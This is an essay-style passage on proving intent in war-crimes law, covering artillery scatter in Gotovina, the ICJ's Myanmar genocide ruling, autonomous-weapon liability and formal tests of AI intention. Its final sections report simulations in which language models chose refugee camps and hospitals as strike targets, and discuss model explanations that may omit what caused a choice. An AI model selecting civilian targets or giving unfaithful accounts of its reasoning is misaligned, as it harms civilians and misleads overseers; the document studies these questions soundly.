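| 150 metres | 41% | 3% | About 2 in 100,000 |
| 250 metres | 73% | 28% | 2% |

A shell that lands 250 metres from a lawful target is fairly suspicious if σ is 75 metres, but unremarkable if σ is 150 metres. At the larger value, two in five shots aimed at that target would count as evidence of a crime under the trial judges' rule.

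What the 50 distant shells in Knin show depends just as heavily on σ. For 900 shots aimed at military targets, the model predicts that fewer than one would land more than 300 metres from its target if σ is 75 metres, but about 120 would if σ is 150. The 50 shells would therefore be almost conclusive evidence that some shots were aimed elsewhere if σ is 75, but weak evidence if it is 150. Rajčić's figure of 70 to 75 metres looks closer to the lower value, but he does not seem to have allowed for wind and temperature, and his "error range" was not necessarily a standard deviation.

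The shells that landed 700 or 800 metres away are harder to explain. Even if σ is 150 metres, the model gives only about a 2% chance that any of 900 shots would land more than 700 metres from the target it was aimed at. σ would have to be about 250 metres for at least one of the 150 or so shells fired at Gračac to be likely to land more than 800 metres off. This supports Agius, although the model leaves out errors such as a faulty propellant charge or a wrongly entered coordinate, which can throw a shell much farther off than ordinary scatter does.

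The model also simplifies how artillery shells scatter. Real shells usually scatter more along the line of fire than across it, and a crosswind can push a whole salvo the same way. A stray shell may land near a different lawful target, so fewer shots aimed at lawful targets would fall outside every 200-metre circle than the table suggests. But gunners who shelled a town at random would also put many shells inside the circles if the town contained enough military targets, so a tribunal using the 200-metre rule could have mistaken some unlawful shots for lawful ones, as well as lawful shots for unlawful ones.

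A better-prepared prosecution case would have included test-firing data or firing tables for each gun at its actual range, and that morning's weather conditions. The judges could then have compared the impacts with those expected from fire aimed at military targets and from indiscriminate fire. The appeals judges blamed the prosecution for not supplying the evidence needed for this comparison.

### The Gambia v. Myanmar

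On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2017. It was the first time the Court had found that a State committed genocide. The vote was nine to six, according to Justice in Conflict's *What the ICJ's ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (2026).

Myanmar said its forces had been fighting an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army. The Court accepted that the group had attacked police and army posts. But according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment, it found many features of the army's response "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) recounts that soldiers killed people with knives and burned others in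 their houses. The Court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 dead. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, and the army's operations destroyed all or part of about 392 villages.

No document or speech openly declared an aim to destroy the Rohingya, so the judges inferred it from conduct. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) examines three villages in detail and several others more briefly, then looks for features that the attacks had in common. This resembles the method in the Galić case. The judgment groups the evidence of intent under four headings:

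- the general context, including discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and forced displacement;
- the selection of Rohingya villages and victims, and the settlement of other communities where Rohingya villages had stood;
- acts that damage the foundations of a group, especially sexual violence and attacks on children;
- how systematic the violence was, and its scale.

The Court had no earlier criminal conviction to build on, unlike in its case on the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica in Bosnia, and it relied partly on two UN bodies that had collected evidence. It treated the findings of one, a fact-finding mission, with some caution because the mission had required only "reasonable grounds to believe". It gave considerable weight to the other, which had collected evidence to the criminal standard. Marko Milanovic considers the Court's own "fully conclusive" standard practically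 indistinguishable from proof beyond reasonable doubt (*Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

The six dissenting judges did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses, but they thought an intention to drive the Rohingya out, or to punish them collectively, could also reasonably explain those abuses. The majority replied that an army can have several motives at once, so it can fight insurgents and expel civilians while also intending to destroy part of a group.

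That reply is correct but does not fully answer the dissent. Even if an intention to destroy is compatible with an intention to expel, the Court cannot necessarily infer both. An army that wants people to leave may kill some of them to frighten the rest. The majority needed evidence that an intention to expel would not easily explain, and the judgment does record attacks on Rohingya who were already fleeing. Cohen and Shany (2026) object in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the Court's approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

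### Why genocidal intent is a different question

To find genocide, judges ask whether the attacker wanted to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, rather than whom he was aiming at. A sniper who shoots a woman in a water queue to demoralise a besieged city makes a civilian the object of attack, but he may not want to destroy the group she belongs to.

The International Court of Justice confirmed that a killing can be an act of genocide even if the law of war permits it. For example, if an army kills enemy soldiers in battle as part of a plan to exterminate their people, those killings could be acts of genocide although the soldiers were lawful targets. The Court also held that whether an army obeyed the law of war can be evidence of what it intended.

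This difference affects how much an alternative explanation helps the accused. The dissenters' explanations, expulsion and collective punishment, might defeat a charge of genocide, but they would not excuse soldiers who deliberately killed villagers. In Gotovina, the alternative was that the gunners had aimed at military targets and missed. If the judges could not rule that out, they could not find the attack unlawful.

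The Myanmar judgment is a limited guide to cases about bombing. Milanovic points out that most of the victims were already in the power of Myanmar's soldiers, so nobody could plausibly describe their deaths as collateral damage. He contrasts this with Gaza, where most deaths have occurred during the fighting. In a case about Gaza, judges would have to infer intention largely from strikes whose targets are disputed.

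### How much weight stated intentions carried

Soldiers from Galić's corps in Sarajevo testified that they had orders not to fire on civilians, but the trial judges gave more weight to the long record of civilians shot in plain view. Similarly, Myanmar's claim that it was fighting terrorists failed because it could not explain the killing of infants.

The judges in the Gotovina case disagreed about what seemingly incriminating statements showed. Shortly before Operation Storm, Croatian leaders and commanders met on the island of Brioni. According to the transcript, Gotovina said that if ordered to strike Knin, "we will destroy it in its entirety in a few hours". The trial judges interpreted the meeting in light of the shelling that followed and found a plan to expel the Serbs. The appeals majority thought Gotovina might have been describing what his artillery could do rather than what he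 meant to do, and that other remarks, about leaving exits for civilians, might have referred to helping them escape the fighting temporarily.

The majority's reading of Gotovina's remark is possible, since generals often boast about their firepower. But Agius was right that the remark is more significant when read alongside an order to put whole towns under fire. If judges set aside every ambiguous statement until other evidence proves the crime, they will rarely give such statements any weight.

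None of the judges in these cases simply took the accused's word about the purpose of an attack. But an attacker's explanation can lead to an acquittal even if the judges do not believe it. The trial judges rejected Rajčić's account of the 2 August order because so many shells had landed far from known targets. Once the appeals judges decided that those shells proved little, the prosecution could no longer rule out his account.

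## Whose intention counts when a weapon selects the target

In the Galić and Gotovina cases, judges could at least ask what the gunners were aiming at. That question is harder to answer when the weapon is autonomous. After a person activates it, its sensors and software select and attack targets without further human intervention, and the person may never learn what it hit or why.

Armed forces already use such weapons. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, they use them mostly against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and under the supervision of an operator who can intervene. The weapon fires when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of tank. This does not require artificial intelligence.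 A landmine, for example, is a crude autonomous weapon whose target profile is enough weight to set it off.

### The law looks for a person

The rules on attacks bind States, armed groups and individuals, not machines. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, for example, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC concludes that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement. Software can measure a vehicle's outline, but a person has to decide whether the outline is sufficient evidence that the vehicle is a tank. A court would therefore ask what the commander, operator or developer intended.

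The ICRC holds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody makes a further decision before it strikes. Lawyers disagree, but the ICRC has a precedent in a 1996 treaty on mines, which applies several of its rules from the moment a soldier lays the mine. Because the commander may be asleep by the time the weapon strikes, the ICRC's view also suits criminal law, which normally requires the guilty act and the guilty mind to coincide.

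### Three ways to hit civilians

Suppose a commander releases loitering munitions, small drones that circle until they find something to attack, over a road that both soldiers and civilians use.

In the first case, the commander wants to stop refugees from leaving, so he sets the target profile to match buses. He is guilty of attacking civilians under every standard, just as if he had used a rifle. On the Katanga pre-trial judges' view of the crime, he is guilty even if no bus appears, provided the attack begins at activation. If a developer had secretly written the profile and the commander thought it matched army trucks, the developer would be guilty instead, because article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime through somebody innocent. But prosecutors would have to connect the developer's work to an armed conflict, which could be difficult if the developer finished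 it in peacetime.

In the second case, the commander wants to hit only army trucks. Tests show that the drones recognise 95% of army trucks but misidentify 2% of civilian trucks as military. Today 10 army trucks and 200 civilian trucks will use the road, and there are enough drones to attack every truck they select.

- Army trucks hit: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- Civilian trucks hit: 0.02 × 200 = 4

The drones classify about 98% of the trucks correctly, yet nearly a third of their strikes hit civilians. If the errors are independent, the chance of hitting at least one civilian truck is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

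If the crime requires direct intent, the commander's guilt is doubtful. The prosecution could argue that he directed the attack at everything matching the profile, knowing that this included civilians. The defence could argue that he directed it at army trucks and regretted the errors. The defence's description fits his aims better, since his plan would work just as well if the drones made no mistakes.

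If knowledge is enough, he is guilty provided that a 98% chance of hitting at least one civilian truck counts as virtual certainty. With only 20 civilian trucks on the road, the chance would fall to 33% and he would be innocent, although the drones and his attitude would be the same. If recklessness is enough, he would be guilty in both situations if the risk was unjustified, for example because an operator could have watched the video and vetoed mistaken strikes.

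The commander's position differs from that of a general who knows that a few of 1,000 separate strikes will go wrong. In each of the general's strikes, an officer believes that the target is military. When the weapon selects the target, nobody forms a belief about any particular truck, so it is hard to see how the commander could claim the usual defence of an honest mistake.

The State's breach is easier to establish. The ICRC considers activating a weapon against military vehicles an indiscriminate attack when civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes. Taken literally, this would forbid using the drones on almost any road with civilian traffic, even though a pilot who made the same errors one truck at a time would not necessarily break the law. An army whose drones made fewer mistakes than its pilots could fairly object to this restriction. The ICRC accepts it because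 it wants to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether.

In the third case, the drones have passed thorough tests, but an unforeseeable fault sends one into a clinic. The commander has not been negligent, and the State has probably not breached its duty to take feasible precautions. Such cases should be rare, because the ICRC expects users to allow for malfunctions, jamming and enemy deception. It also considers a weapon unlawful if its users cannot understand or predict its effects. A commander's defence that nobody could have known what the weapon would do may therefore show that he should not have used it.

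| Case | Direct intent required | Knowledge enough | Recklessness enough | Is the State responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the weapon to kill civilians | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Yes |
| Knows it will misidentify some civilians | Doubtful | Guilty if virtually certain | Guilty if the risk is unjustified | Yes, on the ICRC's view |
| The weapon fails unforeseeably | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably not |

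### Is there a responsibility gap?

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that they create a "responsibility gap", in which civilians die unlawfully but no individual has the mental state that a crime requires. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) attributes the gap to the strict mental standard in article 30 of the Rome Statute.

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Marta Bo, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, examined the mental state required for the crime of attacking civilians when soldiers use semi-autonomous weapons or targeting software. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, she found that even the lower standard of *dolus eventualis* could be too demanding in most such cases, because autonomy changes what the people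 involved perceive and understand. An operator who has ten seconds to respond to a screen reading "97% match" may never consciously accept that the target could be a family. The lower standard would therefore cover the commander who read the drones' test results, but not necessarily the operator who trusted the screen.

Kevin Jon Heller replies that human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake without committing a crime. He thinks the accountability gap matters only if autonomous weapons widen it. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, answers that armies combine people with machines, so nobody can cleanly compare human errors with machine errors. A mistaken strike may begin with a programmer or with a worker who labelled the training images. She also sees no reason to accept the existing gap as inevitable.

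Heller is right about the third case, since a commander is no more criminally liable for a drone's unforeseeable fault than for a rifle's. His comparison works less well in the second case, where the commander knew the error rate beforehand. But a test report showing that rate would be better evidence of what he knew than prosecutors usually have. Bo also argues, in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), that a gross failure to verify a target can itself be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She warns that opaque software could make errors harder to trace, though better logs of each decision would help.

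A related problem arises when an operator sees the weapon making a mistake and does not stop it. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* gives Bo's example of a weapon designed to attack tanks that attacks a bus full of civilians. Article 57 requires attackers to do what they can to call off such an attack, but failing to do so may not be a crime. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that liability for omissions seems to cover only crimes that require a result, such as death. The operator might therefore be guilty of the grave breach in Additional Protocol I, but not of the Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians, which requires no result.

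Those who think existing law suffices often point to command responsibility. But this doctrine normally requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and Rethinking SLIC notes that a robot cannot commit one if it cannot form intent. A commander who activates the weapon is the attacker and can be guilty without the doctrine, but prosecutors must then prove that he had a guilty mind himself. Command responsibility is useful when a human subordinate misuses the weapon, but it does little to resolve the second case.

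### Punishing recklessness or making States pay

One proposal is to make the reckless use of an autonomous weapon a crime, with a lighter sentence than for deliberately attacking civilians, much as manslaughter is punished less severely than murder. States could add this crime to the Rome Statute, which already uses a lower mental standard for recruiting child soldiers. It would cover a commander who knows that his drones will misidentify civilian trucks and skips an easy safeguard. However, confining the crime to autonomous weapons would be odd, since a gunner who shells figures on a ridge without checking who they are is just as reckless. A commander might also avoid reading the test reports, so the rules would need to require him to know the weapon's error rate.

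Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in 2016 that States should be liable for "war torts", serious violations of the law of war involving autonomous weapons, even when no individual is at fault. Victims would not have to prove what anyone intended, which would help when the evidence is classified. The rule could also cover unforeseeable failures if States defined a war tort by the harm done.

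States would have to agree to this liability and to a body to hear the claims. A rich State might treat compensation as a running cost. If the rule covered only autonomous weapons, a State could also avoid liability by using a less accurate weapon with a human operator. A rule for all mistaken strikes would remove that incentive, but States would probably resist it more strongly.

State responsibility already covers the second case, because article 91 of the Protocol can require compensation for a breach. Its main weakness is enforcement. The Dutch government took more than four years to accept responsibility publicly for the bombing of Hawija, and victims of a stronger State may have no court to turn to. New criminal standards would not solve that problem, but no-fault liability might, if States also created a claims body.

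### Weighing harm hours in advance

The forecast that proportionality requires is harder to make for an autonomous weapon. A commander who releases a drone may not know what it will strike hours later, or who will be nearby. The ICRC therefore wants commanders to ensure, when they activate a weapon, that every strike it could make would be lawful, throughout its area of operation and for as long as it is active.

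Suppose a drone is searching for a mobile rocket launcher that is equally likely to be anywhere in a search area. Nine-tenths of the area is empty country. The rest is a village, where a strike would kill 20 civilians. The expected number of civilian deaths is therefore 0.1 × 20 = 2. If destroying the launcher would justify at most five deaths, a strike in the village would plainly be excessive, even though the expected number is within that limit.

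Under the ICRC's approach, the commander may not rely on the average. This is sensible because he can exclude the village from the search area and lose only a tenth of his chance of success. He could also have someone check the launcher's location before the drone strikes. Averaging is easier to defend when the attacker cannot resolve the uncertainty beforehand, as when nobody can tell whether a blast will kill people in the building next door.

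Limits on place, time, target type and scale make the forecast more reliable:

- **Place:** The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to areas without civilians or civilian objects.
- **Time:** A market that is empty at five in the morning may be crowded by nine, so a drone released at four should stop searching well before nine.
- **Target type:** A warship remains a military objective, but a bus carrying soldiers may carry only civilians an hour later. The ICRC would restrict these weapons to objects that are military by nature.
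- **Scale:** Fewer strikes mean fewer possible outcomes to assess. A commander may consider the combined advantage of destroying several radars in one air-defence network, but cannot combine unrelated targets in this way.

The ICRC also wants operators to be able to supervise the weapon and call off an attack in time. If they cannot, the weapon should be able to destroy or disable itself. A commander cannot excuse failing to take a precaution by saying the weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene. If a slower weapon would allow a warning or a last check, the law may require the commander to use it.

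The ICRC thinks machine-learning systems and swarms are probably indiscriminate by nature if their behaviour can be described only through probabilities. That seems too broad, because artillery scatter is also a matter of probability. It matters more whether anyone has measured the weapon's errors in conditions like those where the commander will use it.

### Where the rules stand

Since 2016, States have discussed autonomous weapons in a UN group of governmental experts, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. On 4 September 2026, the group adopted a report with proposed elements of an international instrument. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari objects in *Characterizing Lethal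 Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) that this description could include sensors and data systems that merely might contribute to an attack.

The group's July draft also banned weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and required human judgement and control, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC considered the draft good enough to start negotiations, but criticised the removal of a rule limiting targets to those that are military by nature. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because sensors may be unable to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to raise it.

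In late October, the chair of one of the review conference's committees proposed that States complete a draft treaty by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 21 November, the conference instead agreed that the experts would draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that States would decide only afterwards whether it should be binding (Jurist, 2026, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 States that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. But the conference works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a treaty mandate.

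The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia argues that the existing law of war already governs these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against States' defence interests. They are right that distinction, proportionality and precautions apply without a new treaty. Some automated weapons may also spare civilians, and the UN General Assembly recognised this possibility for new technologies in resolution 80/57. But States can still disagree under the existing rules about when an attack begins and how much foreseeable misidentification is too much. Voluntary norms could clarify those points, but a State could abandon the norms when they became inconvenient.

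American policy leaves commanders considerable freedom. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials had to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary could waive this for urgent military need. The weapons had to complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they could not, they had to stop or get further instructions.

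Even a binding treaty might leave the mental standard unclear. The 1996 treaty on mines requires States to punish people who "wilfully" kill or seriously injure civilians in violation of its rules. If the experts copy that wording, courts will again have to decide whether "wilfully" includes recklessness.

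## How the purposes of an AI system can be tested

Courts try people rather than software, but they may still need to know what purpose the software had. If a drone keeps hitting buses, the case against its developer depends partly on whether the software targets buses or misclassifies them as army trucks. Researchers study this using the concept of functional intention, the purpose they attribute to a system based on how its choices respond to changes in outcomes, whether or not the system experiences anything.

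### Three agents and one depot

Suppose a program has to choose between the two bombs for the rocket depot. It scores each bomb as 100 × the chance of destroying the depot − λ × the expected number of deaths, where λ (lambda) is the penalty per expected death. It then picks the bomb with the higher score.

| Penalty | Option A, small bomb | Option B, large bomb | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 80 − 3 = 77 | 90 − 12 = 78 | B |
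| λ = 2 | 80 − 6 = 74 | 90 − 24 = 66 | A |

The choice switches at λ = 10/9, or about 1.1, where 80 − 3λ = 90 − 12λ. Deaths lower both agents' scores, so neither has a reason to seek them, but the agent with λ = 1 accepts 12 expected deaths while the agent with λ = 2 accepts 3.

The penalty expresses a judgement about proportionality. An agent with penalty λ would accept up to 100/λ deaths for the certain destruction of the depot, which is 100 deaths if λ = 1 and 50 if λ = 2. This limit corresponds to the value V that a human commander has to set. If not attacking scores zero, an agent would refuse to use the large bomb only if λ were above 7.5, and the small one only if λ were above about 27. The agent with λ = 2 would therefore still drop the large bomb if it had no other bomb.

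Suppose a terror agent scores each option at 100 × the chance that it will frighten the neighbouring villages. The villagers will be frightened only if residents of the apartment block die. The terror agent scores the small bomb at 30 and the large bomb at 60, so it picks B. The agent with λ = 1 also picks B, so a good test of intention has to distinguish the two agents.

### Definitions from criminal law

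Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from English and American criminal law. Intent can be attributed to an algorithm only if it can choose between actions, predict their results with its own causal model, follow a plan and prefer some states of the world to others. A learning system that is still trying actions at random to see what happens does not intend the results.

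Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result if four conditions hold:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It can observe or infer the result.
3. It can foresee that its action may cause the result.
4. It aims at the result.

A result can be intended even if it is unlikely. An assassin who takes a very long shot still intends to kill, because otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. An agent also directly intends its means, which are any intermediate results it must bring about to reach its aim.

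Ashton applies the usual near-certainty test for oblique intent in two ways. A side effect is obliquely intended if it would almost certainly follow from the action, or from the action together with the success of the plan. Someone who plants an unreliable bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance therefore obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, because they will almost certainly die if the bomb works, even though it probably won't.

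The deaths at the depot do not meet this standard. Even if every strike that killed residents also destroyed the depot, a successful strike would have a 38% chance (0.3/0.8) of killing residents with the small bomb and a 67% chance (0.6/0.9) with the large one. But if the exploding rockets were certain to flatten the apartments, an agent that knew this would obliquely intend the deaths, even if it had little chance of hitting the depot.

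Ashton's fourth condition is too broad for targeting decisions. An agent meets it by explicitly aiming at a result or by choosing an action when another was less likely to cause that result. The small bomb was less likely to kill residents, so any agent that picks the large bomb would directly intend their deaths. Even an agent that picks the small bomb would intend them, because not attacking is safer still. Ashton defends this "implicit aim" with the example of someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head. Inferring intent is reasonable in that case, but in targeting it would turn nearly all foreseen incidental harm into an attack on civilians. Choosing the more dangerous option is better evidence that the agent passed over a precaution than that it intended the deaths.

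### Intention as a reason for acting

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define an agent as intending to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. The car's destruction is a side effect, since he would start the fire even if the car were going to burn anyway.

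The same reasoning works for the agent that picks the large bomb with λ = 1 and a score of 78:

- If the depot had the same 90% chance of destruction without an attack, not attacking would score 90. The agent would no longer attack, so it intends to destroy the depot.
- If the residents were going to die at the same rate without an attack, not attacking would score −12. The agent would still attack, so it does not intend the deaths.

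If the deaths were guaranteed, not attacking would be worth 60 to the terror agent, the same as dropping the large bomb. The agent therefore intends the deaths as a means of causing fear.

The agent with λ = 2 does not intend deaths either, but sparing people is part of its reason for choosing the small bomb. If the large bomb killed no more people than the small one, it would score 90 − 6 = 84 and the agent would switch to it.

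Agents often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good. Someone may give to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax, and all three belong to the set. The set excludes the charity's newsletter, because leaving it out makes no difference.

To apply the full definition, a researcher draws a causal diagram. The agent can intend an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through the outcome to its score. This makes the idea precise but does not solve the closeness problem. Bennett's terror bomber kills people so that they will appear dead, so the deaths are on the path and count as intended. In Johnston's fortress case, the enemy's screens register only the nuclear explosions. The deaths are on a side branch, so they count as unintended, even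 though the attacker has destroyed whole cities. The researcher also decides which events the diagram shows separately.

Intention in this sense depends on how the agent represents the world. If a program targets a school because its database lists it as a naval building, the program does not intend to hit a school. The same is true of a human planner who believes the database.

Researchers usually cannot read that picture directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. They fix an outcome in the agent's surroundings and check whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always adapts in the best possible way and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

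They applied the behavioural version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end. When experimenters put it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent kept going to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course for the coin.

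Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, it told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention.

Another trial had a less clear result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence alerted the model to what the text was, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Changing one fact in a prompt can change much else about how a language model processes it.

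### Double effect as a computer program

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote the doctrine in formal logic so that a program could check an action against it. They used the doctrine's usual conditions and required the net benefit to exceed a set threshold. They left out a further condition, that the agent would rather not face the choice at all, because it was too hard to formalise.

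The program tests whether a harm is a means by deleting every statement about the people or things involved in it. If the good effect no longer follows, the harm was a means. In tests on two standard puzzles about a runaway trolley heading for two people, the program allowed the agent to divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, but not to push someone in front of it, because without that person's body nothing would stop the trolley.

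If the program deletes the residents, the rockets at the depot still explode, so the residents' deaths are a side effect. If the bomb steers by the residents' body heat, deleting them makes it miss, so the harm to them counts as a means even though nobody needs to die. The method goes wrong, however, when the same person is both harmed and helped. A surgeon's incision hurts a patient but also saves the patient's life. If the program deletes the patient, there is nobody to save, so the method wrongly counts the pain as a means.

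The program cannot represent a 60% risk, and someone has to tell it what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use an example to explain why the agent's scores are not enough to identify its intentions. Two self-driving cars with the same scoring function each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs.

### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, avoid the need to know the agent's goals. They calculate how close its behaviour comes to the best possible way of causing an event:

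intention quotient = (chance of the event given what the agent does − lowest achievable chance) / (highest achievable chance − lowest achievable chance)

The quotient runs from 0 to 1. Its denominator is the agent's "scope of agency", or how much difference the agent could have made. If a pedestrian steps out so late that no car could stop, the scope is close to zero and the quotient is weak evidence. When the result is inconclusive, the researchers vary the scenario, for example by making the pedestrian visible earlier, and average the results. In their simulated traffic case, this separated "intentional" collisions from "accidental" ones.

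In the depot example, the event is that residents die. The chance of this is 30% with the small bomb and 60% with the large one. If these are the only options, the small bomb has a quotient of 0 and the large bomb a quotient of 1. The agent with λ = 1 and the terror agent both get the highest possible score. If not attacking is also an option, the small bomb's quotient rises to 0.5, so the result depends on which alternatives the investigator considers reasonable.

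A wider choice of actions would help distinguish the two agents. Suppose they could also choose option C, a direct hit on the apartments, with a 95% chance of killing 20 residents and a 20% chance of destroying the depot. The terror agent would switch to C and have a quotient of 1. The agent with λ = 1 would value C at 20 − 19 = 1 and stay with the large bomb, so its quotient would fall to 0.6/0.95, or 0.63.

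| Approach | Means | Side effect | Does the agent with λ = 1 intend the deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashton | A result the agent must bring about to reach its aim | Any other result, though an almost certain one is obliquely intended | Not as an explicit aim, but yes as an "implicit" one |
| Ward and colleagues | A result that helps to explain the choice | A result whose guarantee would not make another action as good | No |
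| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | A harm involving people or things the good effect needs | A harm involving people or things the good effect can do without | No |
| Cano Córdoba and colleagues | No separate category | No separate category | The evidence points to yes, with a quotient of 1 |

Ward and colleagues' definition is the most useful of these for targeting, because an investigator can apply it by experiment and it separates the terror agent from the others.

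### What an intention test misses

An investigator could run each agent again with the apartment block empty, and then with bombs that would kill 50 times as many people as in the original case. The table adds an agent with λ = 0, which ignores deaths. In the table, not attacking scores zero.

| Agent | Original case | Empty block | 50 times the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | B | B | B |
| λ = 1 | B | B | No attack |
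| λ = 2 | A | B | No attack |
| Terror agent | B | No reason to attack | B |

The run with the empty block applies O'Donovan's test, and only the terror agent's attack no longer serves its purpose there. The agent with λ = 0 passes the test, although it would drop the large bomb beside a thousand people to raise its chance of success by ten percentage points. It does not intend the deaths but is indifferent to them, which is the problem that led Walzer to require a double intention.

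An intention test also does not show whether the agent identified the target correctly or considered a safer way to attack it. To assess that, an investigator would need the system's error rate, the options it considered and the number of deaths it was prepared to accept.

### How language models choose targets

Unlike the depot agents, language models do not follow a formula that anyone can read, so researchers have to watch what they choose. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated wars with three models that are now old: GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each war, copies of one model controlled six fictional countries for 14 turns. They chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included strikes on five military, five dual-use and five civilian targets.

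All three models chose civilian targets, in 16.7% to 66.7% of runs. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. These were a small share of the countries' actions, since six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation. But the list clearly described the targets as civilian, for example as a refugee camp or a civilian hospital, so a model that chose one had not mistaken it for a military target.

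Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target a casualty figure based on three past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average figure for the models' chosen strikes rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 late in them. The figures are rough, so the rise matters more than the exact numbers.

In the simulations, these models sometimes selected civilian objects from lists that included them. The simulations do not show how often the models would propose such targets unprompted, how versions adapted for military use would behave, or why the models chose as they did. A model might have selected civilian objects to frighten an opponent into surrender, or because it treated the exercise as a game in which refugee camps were worth points.

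Knowing the rules evidently did not prevent these choices. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. One question described a strike likely to cause 15 civilian casualties, and the correct answer restated the rules on proportionality and precautions. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. GPT-4o, which had chosen civilian targets in Drinkall's simulations, tied for the highest score.

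The answers were also fairly easy to guess. Each question had three options, and one of the wrong answers about the 15 casualties was that civilians killed incidentally have no protection under any circumstances. Such a test can show that a model is unfit for targeting, but a high score is weak evidence of how the model will behave when it has to choose.

### Whether a model's explanation is reliable

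A language model, unlike a landmine, can explain its choices. Drinkall had the models write out private reasoning before each set of actions, but analysed only the actions and kept the reasoning for later research. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord warned in 2017 that asking an opaque system what it intends means relying on it to report its internal states honestly.

Sometimes a model's explanation matches its behaviour. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", and said the user would do so only after saying "monkey". The model wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and once the user had said it, the model tried to get them to say "banana". This was an easy case, because the researchers had supplied both the goal and the intermediate step.

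An investigator can check an explanation by treating it as a prediction. Suppose a model writes that it chose the large bomb because that bomb was more likely to destroy the rockets. If that is the reason, the model should switch to the small bomb when both have a 90% chance of success. The agent with λ = 1 would switch, since the small bomb would then score 87 and the large one 78. The terror agent would stay with the large bomb, whatever it had written. The investigator can also add a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but doesn't appear in the written reasoning, that reasoning omits something that helped cause the answer.

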